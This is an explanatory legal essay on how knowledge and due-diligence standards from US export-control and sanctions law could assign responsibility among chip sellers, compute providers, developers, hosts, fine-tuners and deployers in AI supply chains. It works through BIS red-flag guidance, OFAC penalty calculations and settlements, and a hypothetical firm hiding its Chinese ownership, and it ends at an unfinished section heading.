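# Knowledge and Reasonable Diligence Standards for Assigning Responsibility in AI Supply Chains

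## Who does what in an AI supply chain, and what the law means by knowing

An AI supply chain is the network of organizations that provide the chips, computing power, data, models and finishing work behind an AI system. Few companies now do all of this themselves. A bank that screens loan applications with a language model may rely on one company that trained the model, a second that modified it and a third that put it online, and all three may have rented their chips from a fourth. If the system harms applicants, or if one of these companies turns out to be a customer that the law barred the others from supplying, a court or regulator has to decide who is responsible.

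Much of that decision depends on what each company knew. A knowledge standard is the state of mind that a rule requires before a person is liable. Under some rules, the government must prove that the company was aware of the facts. Under others, a court may treat the company as knowing whatever a reasonable company in its place would have found out, so in practice the company needs to investigate. Lawyers call this investigation due diligence. Three older fields of law have long dealt with how much of it a company owes: export control, which restricts who may receive goods such as advanced chips; sanctions, which forbid dealings with listed people and countries; and securities law, which covers what companies tell investors. Courts have decided few such cases about AI, so anyone dividing blame along an AI supply chain has to borrow from these fields.

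### The parties, and what each can see and stop

Six roles matter most. A chip seller designs or distributes the processors. A compute provider rents out computing power for training or running models. A developer trains the original model. A model host runs the site or service where others download the model or use it remotely. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further, usually on its own data. A deployer uses the finished system in its own work or offers it to the public. Data suppliers and end users also take part, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) puts each in its own category.

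One company often holds several of these roles. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, give OpenAI as an example: it is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. They prefer to speak of a network rather than a line, because a firm can be upstream of a company in one deal and downstream of it in another. For assigning blame, then, the role a company played in the particular transaction matters more than what kind of company it is. What each role usually lets a company see and stop is roughly this:

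| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | The direct buyer, the delivery address, the size of the order | The sale, and later sales and support, but not the use of chips already delivered |
| Compute provider | Who holds the account and who pays, how many chips run and for how long; rarely the customer's code or data | The rental, at any moment |
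| Developer | How it trained the model and where the model fails in tests; customers' requests, if they pass through its own servers | Access through its servers; for a model it has published, only the original decision to publish |
| Model host | The account that uploaded a model, the files and their description, the number of downloads | The listing, and remote use on its own machines, but not copies that others have downloaded |
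| Fine-tuner | The data it added, its own test results, the customers it licenses to | Its own release and its own licenses |
| Deployer | The people the system affects, the decisions it produces, the complaints | Its own use of the system, at once |

A supplier can usually stop a customer's use of its product only while the supplier is still running it. A compute provider can end a rental halfway through a job, but a developer that has published its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall them. For that developer, and for a chip seller, the most important decision is whether to publish or sell at all, and they make it when they know least about what the customer will do.

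Lower down the chain, the mismatch is reversed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers are aware of their models' limits and known failures but not of how customers will use them. The companies that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically able, yet they fit it to the setting where the harm happens. The organization that finally uses it understands the use best but may never have heard of the failures that others found earlier. The paper supports this legal argument with earlier scholarship, not with measurements of what companies knew. Microsoft funded the work, though the paper's conclusion that regulators should look past the user to the suppliers hardly favors a large supplier.

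### Why no party sees the whole

A company generally knows the parties it has contracts with, but its knowledge drops off quickly beyond them. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents this as a graph, with a point for each model or dataset and an arrow for each contribution one makes to another. The maker of a component typically knows its direct inputs, and sometimes the inputs to those inputs. If a maker can see *m* steps back, it can't see interactions between components more than *m* steps back.

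Suppose a fine-tuner buys a dataset and trains a downloaded model on it, and the dataset draws on the same material that the developer used to train the model. The finished model may be overconfident on the overlapping part, but the fine-tuner has no reason to suspect this and so does not test for it. Hopkins and colleagues leave computing power out of their graphs, so extending the idea to chip sellers and compute providers is an inference. It is an easy one, because a data center that rents to a reseller has a contract with the reseller but not with the reseller's customers.

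Scholars of algorithms use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see. *Position is Power* (2025) applies it to system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of whatever the user types. Each organization in the chain can add its own instructions and can see only those, although the combination shapes the model's output. The paper leaves open the question of whether a company should be responsible only for its own instructions or also for how they interact with instructions it has never seen.

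Contracts only partly explain why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the organization using an AI system. Reed and colleagues give three reasons. The supplier may withhold the knowledge, most likely for commercial confidentiality. The supplier may not realize that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise from the way several companies' contributions interact, and appear only once the system is in use. Asking the supplier therefore helps with due diligence only where the supplier knows about the risk. In the other cases, somebody has to test the system.

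It is also hard to work out afterwards what each company contributed. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup, which can't be separated again the way Lego bricks can. An investigator cannot easily tell which of a fine-tuned model's behaviors came from the original training and which from the later training. Hopkins and colleagues also found, by proof and by experiment, that explanations of a system's decisions become less faithful as the chain grows longer and wider. Even with every company's files, an investigator might therefore struggle to say whose work caused the harm.

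Outsiders can't see the whole supply chain either. Cen and colleagues built their map from more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026, and it links about 9,700 organizations. It omits private deals, and its coverage is densest around the 36 large model providers with which the search began. Small resellers that rent out chips in foreign data centers typically don't issue press releases, so the map can miss them.

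Companies can use all this to their advantage. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes each boundary between organizations as a chance to shift blame to another organization, and quotes one engineer as saying, "I am just using someone else's component." Whether that works as a defense depends on the state of mind the rule requires.

### Seven states of mind

A knowledge standard determines which kinds of ignorance excuse a defendant. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a criminal law template that the American Law Institute drafted and many US states have drawn on, ignorance or mistake is a defense if it rules out the state of mind that the offense requires. The same ignorance can therefore excuse a defendant under one rule but not under another. The standards range from the hardest on the defendant to the easiest.

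Strict liability needs no proof of knowledge or carelessness. A driver who overstays a parking meter owes the fine even if she honestly misread the clock. Criminal law mostly reserves strict liability for minor offenses. For example, the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* requires a particular state of mind for a misdemeanor or felony but not for a violation.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, whatever the person believed. If a shopkeeper mops the floor without putting out a sign and a customer slips, the shopkeeper is not excused because she never thought of the danger, since she should have. That is enough in an ordinary lawsuit for damages. The *Model Penal Code* sets a higher bar for criminal negligence, requiring that the failure to notice the risk be a gross departure from reasonable care.

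Constructive knowledge also concerns what a person should have found out, but its legal effect is different. A court can treat someone who did not know a fact as though he had known it, so that he meets a rule that requires knowledge. Someone who buys a house without checking the land register may have to put up with a neighbor's registered right of way, because a court would treat him as knowing what the register would have shown. Rules often express this standard with the words "should have known" or "reason to know".

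Recklessness means disregarding an obvious risk in an extreme departure from ordinary care. In criminal law, the person sees the risk and goes ahead anyway, and this awareness separates recklessness from negligence. The harm need not be probable. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four justices, gave the example of speeding through a crowded area, which can be reckless even though the chance of hitting anyone is far below 50 percent.

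A willfully blind person, unlike a reckless one, believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. For example, a man buys a nearly new bicycle from a stranger at a tenth of its price and changes the subject when the seller starts to explain where it came from. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court said that a willfully blind defendant "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts", while a reckless one "merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk" (quoted in Rantanen, 2011). Under the *Model Penal Code*, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge even if the person did not avoid confirming it, unless the person actually believes the fact is false. The US export rules also count awareness of a high probability as knowledge.

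Actual knowledge means being aware that a fact is true or practically certain. Receiving a document that states the fact is not enough, as the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020). Christopher Sulyma worked at Intel from 2010 to 2012. Intel's plan administrators emailed him about a website whose documents showed that his retirement money was partly in hedge funds. He visited the site repeatedly but testified that he did not remember reviewing those documents. When he sued in 2015, the administrators argued that he had missed the deadline, which was three years from the day he gained "actual knowledge" of the alleged breach. The Court held that the deadline depended on when Sulyma became aware of the facts, even if a diligent person might have learned them earlier. It added that a defendant could still prove awareness by circumstantial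 evidence, or argue willful blindness. Where a rule requires actual knowledge, a company whose staff received a warning and never opened it could try the same argument as Sulyma.

Intent, the last of the seven, means that the person aims at the result. Kagan's opinion in *Borden*, as Courthouse News quoted it, uses two drivers to distinguish intent from knowledge. The first acts with intent because he steers straight at a neighbor he hates, wanting to hit him. The second is a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in the road and keeps going. He acts with knowledge because he knows he will hit the pedestrian, though he would prefer a clear road.

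The *Model Penal Code* ranks four mental states from highest to lowest: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A prosecutor who proves a higher one also satisfies any rule that requires a lower one. If a criminal provision doesn't specify a mental state, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. Constructive knowledge is harder to place in this ranking because a company can be treated as knowing something it never suspected. In that respect, "should have known" is closer to negligence than to knowledge.

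### An invented case: Firm F

Firm F is hypothetical, but nothing it does is unusual. It uses a reseller to rent 1,000 Nvidia H100s, chips built for training and running AI models, in a data center in Malaysia. The reseller buys computing time from the data center's operator and sells it on. F hides that its ultimate parent company is Chinese. F downloads from a hosting site an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for others to use. It fine-tunes the model on the rented chips, uploads its own version to the site and licenses that version to a lender, which uses it to price loans. The model overstates some borrowers' risk, so they pay more interest than their records warrant.

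There are two wrongs to assign, the breach of US export rules and the harm to the borrowers. For the first, we assume that supplying F with these chips required a license because of its parent, and that nobody applied for one. F is involved in both wrongs, and its responsibility for the export breach is easy to establish because it knew who owned it. But F may be a shell company with no assets, beyond the reach of an American court, in which case we have to ask who else should have known.

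On the export side, the chain runs from Nvidia to the data center's operator, then to the reseller, and then to F. Only the reseller deals with F directly. The operator can see that a customer is using 1,000 chips but may not know the customer's name. On the lending side, the developer deals with F only through the license terms attached to the download. The host has F's account and uploaded files, F has its training data and test results, and the lender deals with the borrowers.

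The two wrongs also involve different kinds of fact. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person knows of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists, and knows of a result if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. F's ownership is a circumstance. It was true when the reseller signed the contract, and company records or a direct question might have revealed it, so a court can ask what the reseller failed to find out. The harm to the borrowers is a result that nobody could have looked up when the developer published the weights, so a court can ask only whether the developer failed to foresee it. The lender's position changes once borrowers start to complain, because the harm is then a fact in its own files.

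## Export controls: how ignored warning signs become knowledge

Suppose Firm F's reseller never learned who owned F but had reason to wonder. Whether the reseller "knew" depends on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of commercial goods, software and technology, including advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Under the EAR, a company can be treated as knowing a fact even if none of its employees was sure of it.

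### The definition, phrase by phrase

The EAR's definition of knowledge includes "positive knowledge" that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur. The reseller has this actual knowledge if F emails it to say who F's parent is. The definition also includes "an awareness of a high probability" that the circumstance exists or will occur.

A company rarely admits to such awareness, so BIS or a court infers it from evidence of "conscious disregard of facts known to a person" or "willful avoidance of facts". The reseller's account manager consciously disregards a fact if she notices that F's invoices go to a head office in Shenzhen and processes the order without asking about it. She willfully avoids facts if she tells F not to send its ownership papers. In both examples she had a warning and understood it. The definition does not mention a reseller that had no warning, or that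 had one and honestly missed its meaning.

The wording has been in the EAR since 1996, according to *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, a guide for exporters by Carlson and Huneke, a consultant and a lawyer. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, has used the same test since 1988. The guide describes a bribery case that shows how prosecutors prove awareness. The defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in the country and that sales of state companies there were especially prone to it. He also knew of press reports alleging that his partner had acted corruptly before, and he put shell companies between himself and the partner. Although none of these facts proves a bribe, together they showed that he was aware of a high probability of one.

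The EAR's definition treats "know", "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of one term with one meaning. Elsewhere in the law, "reason to know" usually refers to constructive knowledge, which covers what a company should have found out. Under the EAR, a company has "reason to know" a fact only if it knows the fact or is aware of a high probability of it. A company that should have discovered a fact but never suspected it therefore does not meet the definition.

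BIS's *Record of Comments* on a 2004 proposal to change the definition includes a letter from the Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer, a group of trade associations. According to the coalition, Congress adopted the high-probability test for the bribery law in 1988 to replace "reason to know", and the Commerce Department then copied the test into its export rules. On this account, the EAR define "reason to know" by the test that had replaced it in the bribery law.

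By contrast, U.S. Treasury's *Knowledge* (2024), the definition in its rule on American investment abroad, lists actual knowledge, awareness of a high probability, and reason to know as three separate alternatives. BIS could reply that its definition may not be exhaustive because it begins with "includes." But the text and the history favor the narrower reading. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a reasonable-person test, which would have been unnecessary if the definition had clearly contained one.

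### Which rules depend on knowledge

Many export rules apply regardless of what the exporter knew. An exporter looks up its product on the Commerce Control List, which classifies sensitive items, and checks whether that class needs a license for the destination country. If it does, an exporter that ships without one has broken the rule, even if it believed no license was necessary. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving knowledge. In its comments on the 2004 proposal, the American Bar Association's international law section cited a 1993 appeals court decision, *Iran Air v. Kugelman*, for this strict liability. Criminal liability, by contrast, requires prosecutors to prove that the violation was willful.

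Knowledge matters most in two other groups of rules. One is end-use controls, often called catch-all rules, which cover products that ordinarily need no license. Under the 2005 edition of *Title 15* of the Code of Federal Regulations, for example, an exporter needed a license to send any item covered by the EAR to most countries if it knew the item would go to certain nuclear uses. Similar rules cover missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and military intelligence. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025), BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to foreign data centers could trigger the weapons and military-intelligence rules if the chips were for training AI models on behalf of companies based in China.

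The other group is General Prohibition Ten, which BIS summarizes as a ban on proceeding with a transaction with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Nobody may buy, sell, finance, store, transport, use or service an item with knowledge of a violation connected with it, so the prohibition can apply to companies that had no part in the original export. If the unlicensed supply to Firm F broke a rule based on product and destination, the supplier could owe a civil penalty without having heard of F's parent. A bank that later financed the servers would break General Prohibition Ten only if it had knowledge of the violation.

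### The "Know Your Customer" guidance

BIS explains how to act under the knowledge standard in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to the EAR. An exporter starts by looking for red flags, abnormal circumstances suggesting that a product is going to the wrong user, use or country. BIS gives 29 examples, which it says are not exhaustive. They include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers and a customer requesting 120-volt equipment for a country that uses 220 volts. One that closely fits chip resellers is an order, particularly for advanced computing items, whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain when the seller would normally know who it is. BIS published another list of red flags for AI chip sales in May 2025.

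If there is a red flag, the exporter must inquire into the end use, the end user or the country of destination. Otherwise, it may rely on what the customer tells it and has no general duty to check, so the guidance protects an exporter that believes a customer's plausible but false statements.

An exporter must not "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach it. BIS's example is a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss what the product is for. Such a policy doesn't protect the company, and BIS usually treats it as a reason for a heavier penalty. Staff also need to know what to do with a warning, because BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company. Export Law Blog pointed out that the definition of knowledge leaves open when a company, as opposed to an employee, knows something. In its 2004 comments, the computer maker Sun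 Microsystems called knowledge an "anthropomorphic concept" when applied to a multinational, because one customer's details may be scattered among many offices.

After the inquiry, the exporter reassesses everything it has learned. It may proceed if the answers explain the red flag, but if they do not and it proceeds, it risks being found to have had knowledge. An exporter that still has doubts should either drop the transaction or give BIS all the relevant information, usually in a license application, and wait.

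The order itself is the first warning sign for F's reseller, because F is a new company with almost no business history and wants 1,000 H100s. If the reseller asks who owns F and receives convincing forged records showing a Singaporean owner, it can probably proceed without having knowledge. If F refuses to answer and the reseller signs anyway, the reseller has consciously disregarded a refusal it knew about. If the reseller decides never to ask such customers about ownership, BIS could call that willful avoidance.

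BIS states that the guidance does not change or interpret the EAR, so failing to investigate is best understood as evidence of knowledge, not as a separate offense. A red flag doesn't prove that the customer is lying, and a company that misses one through carelessness isn't necessarily aware of a high probability that anything is wrong. In practice, though, the company may find it hard to persuade BIS that its staff really did overlook an obvious warning.

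In September 2025, BIS added a warning sign that carried a stricter duty. If an exporter knew that a foreign party to the deal had an owner on certain restricted lists, it had to find out the size of that owner's stake or obtain any license the owner would need. BIS suspended this entry two months later, until November 9, 2026.

### The 2004 proposal

In October 2004 BIS tried to close the gap between what a company suspected and what a careful company would have suspected. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) contained four changes to the definition:

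- A company would have knowledge of a fact if a reasonable person in its situation would conclude that the fact was more likely than not.
- "More likely than not" would replace "high probability" throughout.
- Conscious disregard and willful avoidance would become examples of the evidence for awareness, leaving room for other kinds.
- The words "known to a person" would disappear from the phrase about disregarded facts.

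BIS maintained that the new probability threshold changed nothing in practice. In its experience, companies already treated a fact that was more likely than not as highly probable, and those with strong compliance programs wouldn't proceed in either case. It also thought "more likely than not" was better understood.

The proposal lengthened the list of red flags from 12 to 23. The new ones included a delivery address in a free trade zone, a customer that spelled its name differently on different shipments, and a customer suspected of dealing with embargoed countries. BIS also planned to delete the statement that the guidance does not change or interpret the EAR.

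BIS fitted the duty to each company's role, which was the most useful part of its approach for a supply chain with many parties. It expected a manufacturer to recognize when a customer's specifications didn't match the stated use. A stop on the shipping route that made no sense could be a red flag for a freight forwarder but not for the exporter. BIS also expected a more thorough inquiry from a company selling custom equipment in an industry it knew well than from a distributor of off-the-shelf goods.

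In return, BIS offered a safe harbor that would protect a company from liability if it followed a set of steps. The company would first obtain any license that the product or destination required, then check the parties against the government's restricted lists, and finally identify and resolve every red flag. Before shipping, it would mail BIS a written report of the red flags and how it had resolved them. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. It could agree, disagree and ask for more information, notify the company that it needed a license, or take more time.

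A company could not treat silence as agreement. If BIS had not replied by the date it gave, the company had to call and be told that no reply was coming. It also could not apply for a license for the same transaction while BIS was reviewing the report. Even BIS's agreement would not protect a company that had left out relevant facts or whose own staff actually believed the problem was more likely than not. The safe harbor therefore protected a company only from being held to what a reasonable person would have concluded.

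BIS received 18 comments, nine of them from associations. The most common objection was that BIS was changing the standard while calling the change a clarification. One commenter, David Kirby, suggested that most people would take "high probability" to mean perhaps 80 to 100 percent, and "more likely than not" to mean 51 percent or more. The Semiconductor Industry Association described the new test as "on the edge of flipping a coin". The SBA Office of Advocacy (2004), which represents small businesses within the US government, cited bankruptcy cases in which courts had treated the two phrases as different levels of proof. Up to 106 of the 149 organizations that applied for knowledge-based licenses in 2003 were small, by BIS's count.

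The reasonable-person test drew a separate complaint from the Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer, which argued that BIS would be relabeling negligence as knowledge. The bar association's international law section went further and predicted that the new standard would differ little from strict liability in practice. That overstates the point, since an exporter would still have had a defense if a reasonable person would have believed the same thing.

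The section's better argument was that companies might already refuse transactions when a problem is "more likely than not", because they want to stay well clear of the legal threshold. If BIS lowered the legal threshold to that point, it wrote, companies would lower their own too, perhaps to any evidence of a problem. Boeing gave the example of aircraft servicing, which General Prohibition Ten covers. A lower threshold could force a company to stop maintaining an airliner in use by its legitimate operator, with consequences for passenger safety.

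Some of the new red flags were too broad. Many European and Canadian companies trade lawfully with countries that the United States embargoes, so nearly every large foreign customer would have raised a red flag. The industry coalition objected that "when everything is a red flag, then nothing is a red flag", adapting a remark by Justice Potter Stewart about government secrets. Several commenters also expected few companies to use the safe harbor, because a license application could be just as quick and would give a firmer answer. The industry coalition objected that the safe harbor would be available only to companies that could prove they didn't need it.

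Most commenters were exporters, trade associations or their lawyers, and they predicted costs rather than measuring them. They mainly argued that BIS had little reason to adopt the new wording if it changed nothing, and owed the public an explanation if it changed something. That argument doesn't depend on cost. In October 2006, BIS withdrew the proposal in a notice of the same title, *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2006). BIS had considered several modifications and concluded that the rule would neither clarify the public's responsibilities nor make the regulations more effective.

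BIS kept the high-probability definition and later lengthened the red-flag list by other means. Anyone who argues that "reason to know" already means "should have known" in the EAR has to explain why BIS proposed adding that standard and then withdrew the proposal. The withdrawal doesn't prove that the existing definition excludes a reasonable-person test, since an agency can abandon a proposal for many reasons.

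### When BIS supplies the knowledge

BIS can require a license without proving what a company suspected. It can send the company an "is informed" letter, notifying it that a specified kind of export or customer requires a license. The company must then apply, whatever it previously knew or believed about the end use.

Because a letter goes to one company, its competitors may be free to keep selling to the same customer. The industry coalition raised this problem in 2004, when BIS listed such notices among its possible replies to a safe-harbor report. The coalition wanted BIS to publish the customer's name promptly, so that an exporter that reported its doubts wouldn't lose the sale to a rival that hadn't asked.

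After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS began to publish a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent violation of the EAR. Peter Lichtenbaum, who had signed the 2004 proposal as an assistant secretary of commerce and later became a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling, writes in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that General Prohibition Ten had until then mostly come up when companies disclosed their own violations. He explains that the list gave the whole industry knowledge of a high probability that those flights were illegal, so anyone who then serviced a listed plane without permission met the knowledge test.

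BIS extended the method to AI chips on May 13, 2025. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) covers chips above the US control threshold that come from companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. It names three Huawei chips: the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The reasoning runs in four steps:

1. Such chips were probably designed with US software or technology, or made with equipment derived from it, so the EAR cover them even if nobody in the United States handled them.
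2. The designer therefore probably needed a US license to send its design files to the factory, and the factory probably needed one to send the finished chips back.
3. Unless somebody obtained those licenses, the chips probably exist because of a violation.
4. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to use an item with knowledge of a violation, and awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge.

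Before using such a chip, a company should confirm with its supplier that BIS authorized both transfers. The guidance exempts companies that obtain a chip solely to analyze it, for example through destructive testing. Hughes Hubbard concluded that, to comply, a data center would have to stop using chips it had already installed until its supplier confirmed the authorization or someone obtained it.

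The presumption has weaker support than the aircraft list. The list identified particular planes and flights, while the chip guidance infers violations from how a whole class of chips is normally made. A company can rebut the presumption with evidence that its chips were licensed. According to Lichtenbaum, a company without such evidence may be liable, which in practice leaves the user to prove a fact that only the designer and the factory are likely to know. A company that never saw the notice could argue that it didn't know what the notice said, as Sulyma did about his retirement documents. But the EAR's test is broader than actual knowledge, and if a chip buyer avoided reading BIS's notices, that would be evidence of willful avoidance.

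China objected to the US guidance on Huawei. Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance on Huawei* (2025) reported that BIS had removed some wording from its press release but kept the guidance and its list of presumptively restricted chips. A company operating in both countries may therefore risk US penalties for using the chips and Chinese legal action for refusing to use them.

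The guidance also leaves unclear how far the prohibition extends beyond the chips' users. Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials told industry groups the prohibition would cover a supplier of parts that a third party builds into a server containing one of these chips, and a software company whose updates support the chip. He doubts the legal basis, since the parts supplier arguably isn't using or servicing the chip. His clients may well include such suppliers, but the objection follows from the prohibition's terms, which require the forbidden activity to involve the item connected with the violation.

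## Sanctions: liability without knowledge, penalties set by it

Lack of knowledge is a defense for a company that honestly missed a warning under the EAR's end-use rules, but not for one facing a civil penalty for serving a sanctioned customer. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US sanctions, lists "blocked persons", the people and organizations with whom Americans may not deal and whose property they must freeze. The regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, allow a civil penalty against "any person who violates" a sanctions rule and do not mention that person's state of mind. Prosecutors must prove willfulness only for criminal penalties, which run up to a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

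What the company knew matters later, when OFAC decides whether to impose a penalty and how large to make it.

### Serving a customer nobody recognized

Checking names against OFAC's list is not enough to avoid a violation. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own half or more of it, even if its name is not on the list. If a blocked person owned all of Firm F, an American reseller could search the list for F's name, find nothing, and still violate sanctions by renting chips to F.

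OFAC applies the rule to small companies and accidental violations. In October 2026 Pegasus Worldwide Logistics, a California freight forwarder with about a dozen employees, agreed to pay $175,015. According to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog, the company had arranged the shipment of a machine from a sanctioned Chinese supplier without recognizing the supplier, and at first gave an incomplete answer to an OFAC subpoena.

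TradeStation, an online broker, had software to block users in sanctioned places. According to Mondaq's *OFAC Settles Violations of Sanctions Involving Prohibited Securities Trading*, a new program accidentally disabled one layer of blocking, an employee forgot to switch another back on after an update, and the automated test meant to catch the problem also failed. KPMG's *U.S. OFAC announces $1.1 million settlement with online brokerage firm* (2026) reported that TradeStation agreed in March 2026 to pay $1,110,661 over 481 apparent violations involving people in Iran, Syria and Crimea. An AI company that blocks countries by internet address could fail in the same way.

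### What OFAC asks about knowledge

OFAC can fine a violator, but its Enforcement Guidelines, an appendix to the *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations*, also let it close the case, send a cautionary letter or formally record the violation without a fine. The Guidelines list eleven factors, two of them about state of mind, for choosing among these responses and setting the amount of any fine.

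Factor A is willful or reckless violation of the law. A company acts willfully if it decides to act knowing that doing so would violate US law. It acts recklessly if it disregards sanctions requirements or fails to exercise "a minimal degree of caution or care", and OFAC asks whether warning signs should have alerted it. This standard is broader than recklessness in criminal law, where the defendant must have been aware of the risk. OFAC also considers whether the company hid its conduct, whether the violation was part of a pattern, and how senior the people involved were.

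Factor B is awareness of the conduct. A sales manager who knows that a customer is in Crimea has this awareness, even without knowing that sanctions forbid the sale. If the company had no actual knowledge, OFAC asks whether it had reason to know, meaning that it should have known from "all readily available information" and with reasonable due diligence. This is ordinary constructive knowledge, so a company that carelessly overlooks a clue may have "reason to know" for OFAC but not for BIS, whose definition is narrower.

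For a corporation, OFAC looks mainly at what supervisors and managers knew and, if they didn't know, why not. A business process designed to keep managers ignorant counts against the company, while one that had a legitimate purpose but made knowledge difficult is easier to excuse. A cloud company that encrypts customers' files for privacy would presumably argue that its ignorance of their contents is excusable, but it would have a harder time explaining why it never asked who owned the account.

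OFAC's director or deputy director then decides whether the case is "egregious", meaning a particularly serious violation that calls for a strong response. In deciding, they place particular emphasis on Factors A and B. The Guidelines set no numerical threshold.

### Working the four boxes

The base penalty depends on that finding and on whether the company voluntarily disclosed the violation. A disclosure counts as voluntary only if it reaches OFAC before, or at the same time as, any government agency discovers the violation. If a bank blocks a company's payment and files the legally required report, the company's later disclosure doesn't count, even if the company didn't know about the report.

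Suppose an American company sells access to an AI model, and one customer pays it $50,000 a month for twenty months. A blocked company owns 60 percent of the customer, so the customer is blocked too, and each payment is a violation. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind many sanctions programs, sets the maximum penalty per violation at $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Twice $50,000 is $100,000, so the maximum for each payment is $377,700.

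OFAC (2025) set that figure in January 2025. Agencies normally raise such amounts every year for inflation, but a government shutdown left the October 2025 price data unpublished. The White House budget office therefore told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts (Baker McKenzie, *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*).

| | The company disclosed it | OFAC learned of it another way |
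|---|---|---|
| **Not egregious** | Half of each payment: 20 × $25,000 = **$500,000** | A scheduled amount for each payment: 20 × $100,000 = **$2,000,000** |
| **Egregious** | Half the maximum: 20 × $188,850 = **$3,777,000** | The maximum: 20 × $377,700 = **$7,554,000** |

The scheduled amounts rise in steps, so a payment of at least $50,000 but less than $100,000 counts as $100,000, while one of $49,999 counts as $50,000. If the customer had paid a dollar less each month, the amount in the top right box would be $1,000,000.

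The company would probably face the lowest base penalty if it had checked the customer's name, found nothing, later discovered the owner and reported itself. If a sales manager had seen the owner's name on the contract and approved the account anyway, OFAC could find the case egregious, which would raise the base penalty to $3,777,000 despite the disclosure. At this payment size, a company that knew and reported itself faces a higher base penalty than one that didn't know and was caught. For payments between $100,000 and $377,700, the company that didn't know faces the higher penalty.

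OFAC then adjusts the base penalty, generally reducing it by 25 to 40 percent for substantial cooperation without a voluntary disclosure, and by up to 25 percent for a first violation. The twenty payments would count as a single first violation if OFAC dealt with them in one notice.

A real case from February 2026 also involved twenty violations. OFAC (2026) settled for $3,777,000 with an American who had served as an executive and board member of four Syrian real estate companies while sanctions on Syria were in force. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026), OFAC had found the violations egregious and not disclosed, and the settlement was half the maximum penalty for twenty violations.

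One company can have both egregious and non-egregious violations. Exodus sells a cryptocurrency wallet, software through which customers reach other companies' exchanges, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that Exodus processed no transactions itself. OFAC nevertheless held it answerable for 254 violations, finding 12 egregious and 242 not. The base penalty was $4,774,400, which matches 12 maximum penalties, or $4,532,400, plus $1,000 for each of the other 242. The 12 egregious violations, fewer than 5 percent of the total, accounted for about 95 percent of the base.

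### Microsoft: customers behind resellers

Microsoft's settlement with OFAC, announced alongside one with BIS (OFAC, 2023), shows how a large software company can lose track of its customers. Microsoft's Russian subsidiary found customers through licensed resellers and helped negotiate bulk agreements. The reseller then agreed on a final price and signed a contract with the customer, and Microsoft's Irish subsidiary billed the reseller once a year, according to Radical Compliance's *Microsoft Fined $3.3M on Sanctions* (2023). Between 2012 and 2019, this arrangement led to 1,339 apparent violations involving Russia and Ukraine, Cuba, Iran and Syria, on about $12 million of sales.

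OFAC traced the violations to incomplete or inaccurate information about end customers and to weak screening. According to Orrick (2023), Microsoft did not combine the identifying details in its various databases, was slow to screen existing customers, and missed common variations of blocked companies' names. Some of the Russian staff also appear to have evaded the screening deliberately. After OFAC blocked the Russian company Stroygazmontazh in 2014, Microsoft's screening rejected one of its subsidiaries. Employees then placed the orders using a pseudonym for the subsidiary, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft to Pay $3.3 Million to Settle Export Controls, Sanctions Violations* (2023).

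Microsoft faced a maximum penalty of $404,646,121.89. OFAC found that the case was non-egregious and that Microsoft had voluntarily disclosed it, which reduced the base penalty to $5,960,531.72. Microsoft paid half of that, $2,980,265.86. According to WTTL's *Microsoft Settles with OFAC and BIS for Violations*, OFAC counted reckless disregard for sanctions as an aggravating factor, so recklessness does not by itself make a case egregious. It probably helped Microsoft that OFAC had no evidence that the company's American offices or management knew of the conduct.

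BIS fined Microsoft another $624,013 under its own penalty rules. The fine covered seven occasions in 2016 and 2017 when the Russian staff caused the Irish subsidiary to make software deals that breached the EAR (Bass, Berry & Sims, *International Trade Enforcement Roundup*, 2023). BIS credited $276,382 because of the OFAC settlement, so Microsoft owed the two agencies $3,327,896.86 in total.

### Extreme Networks: warnings in the company's own files

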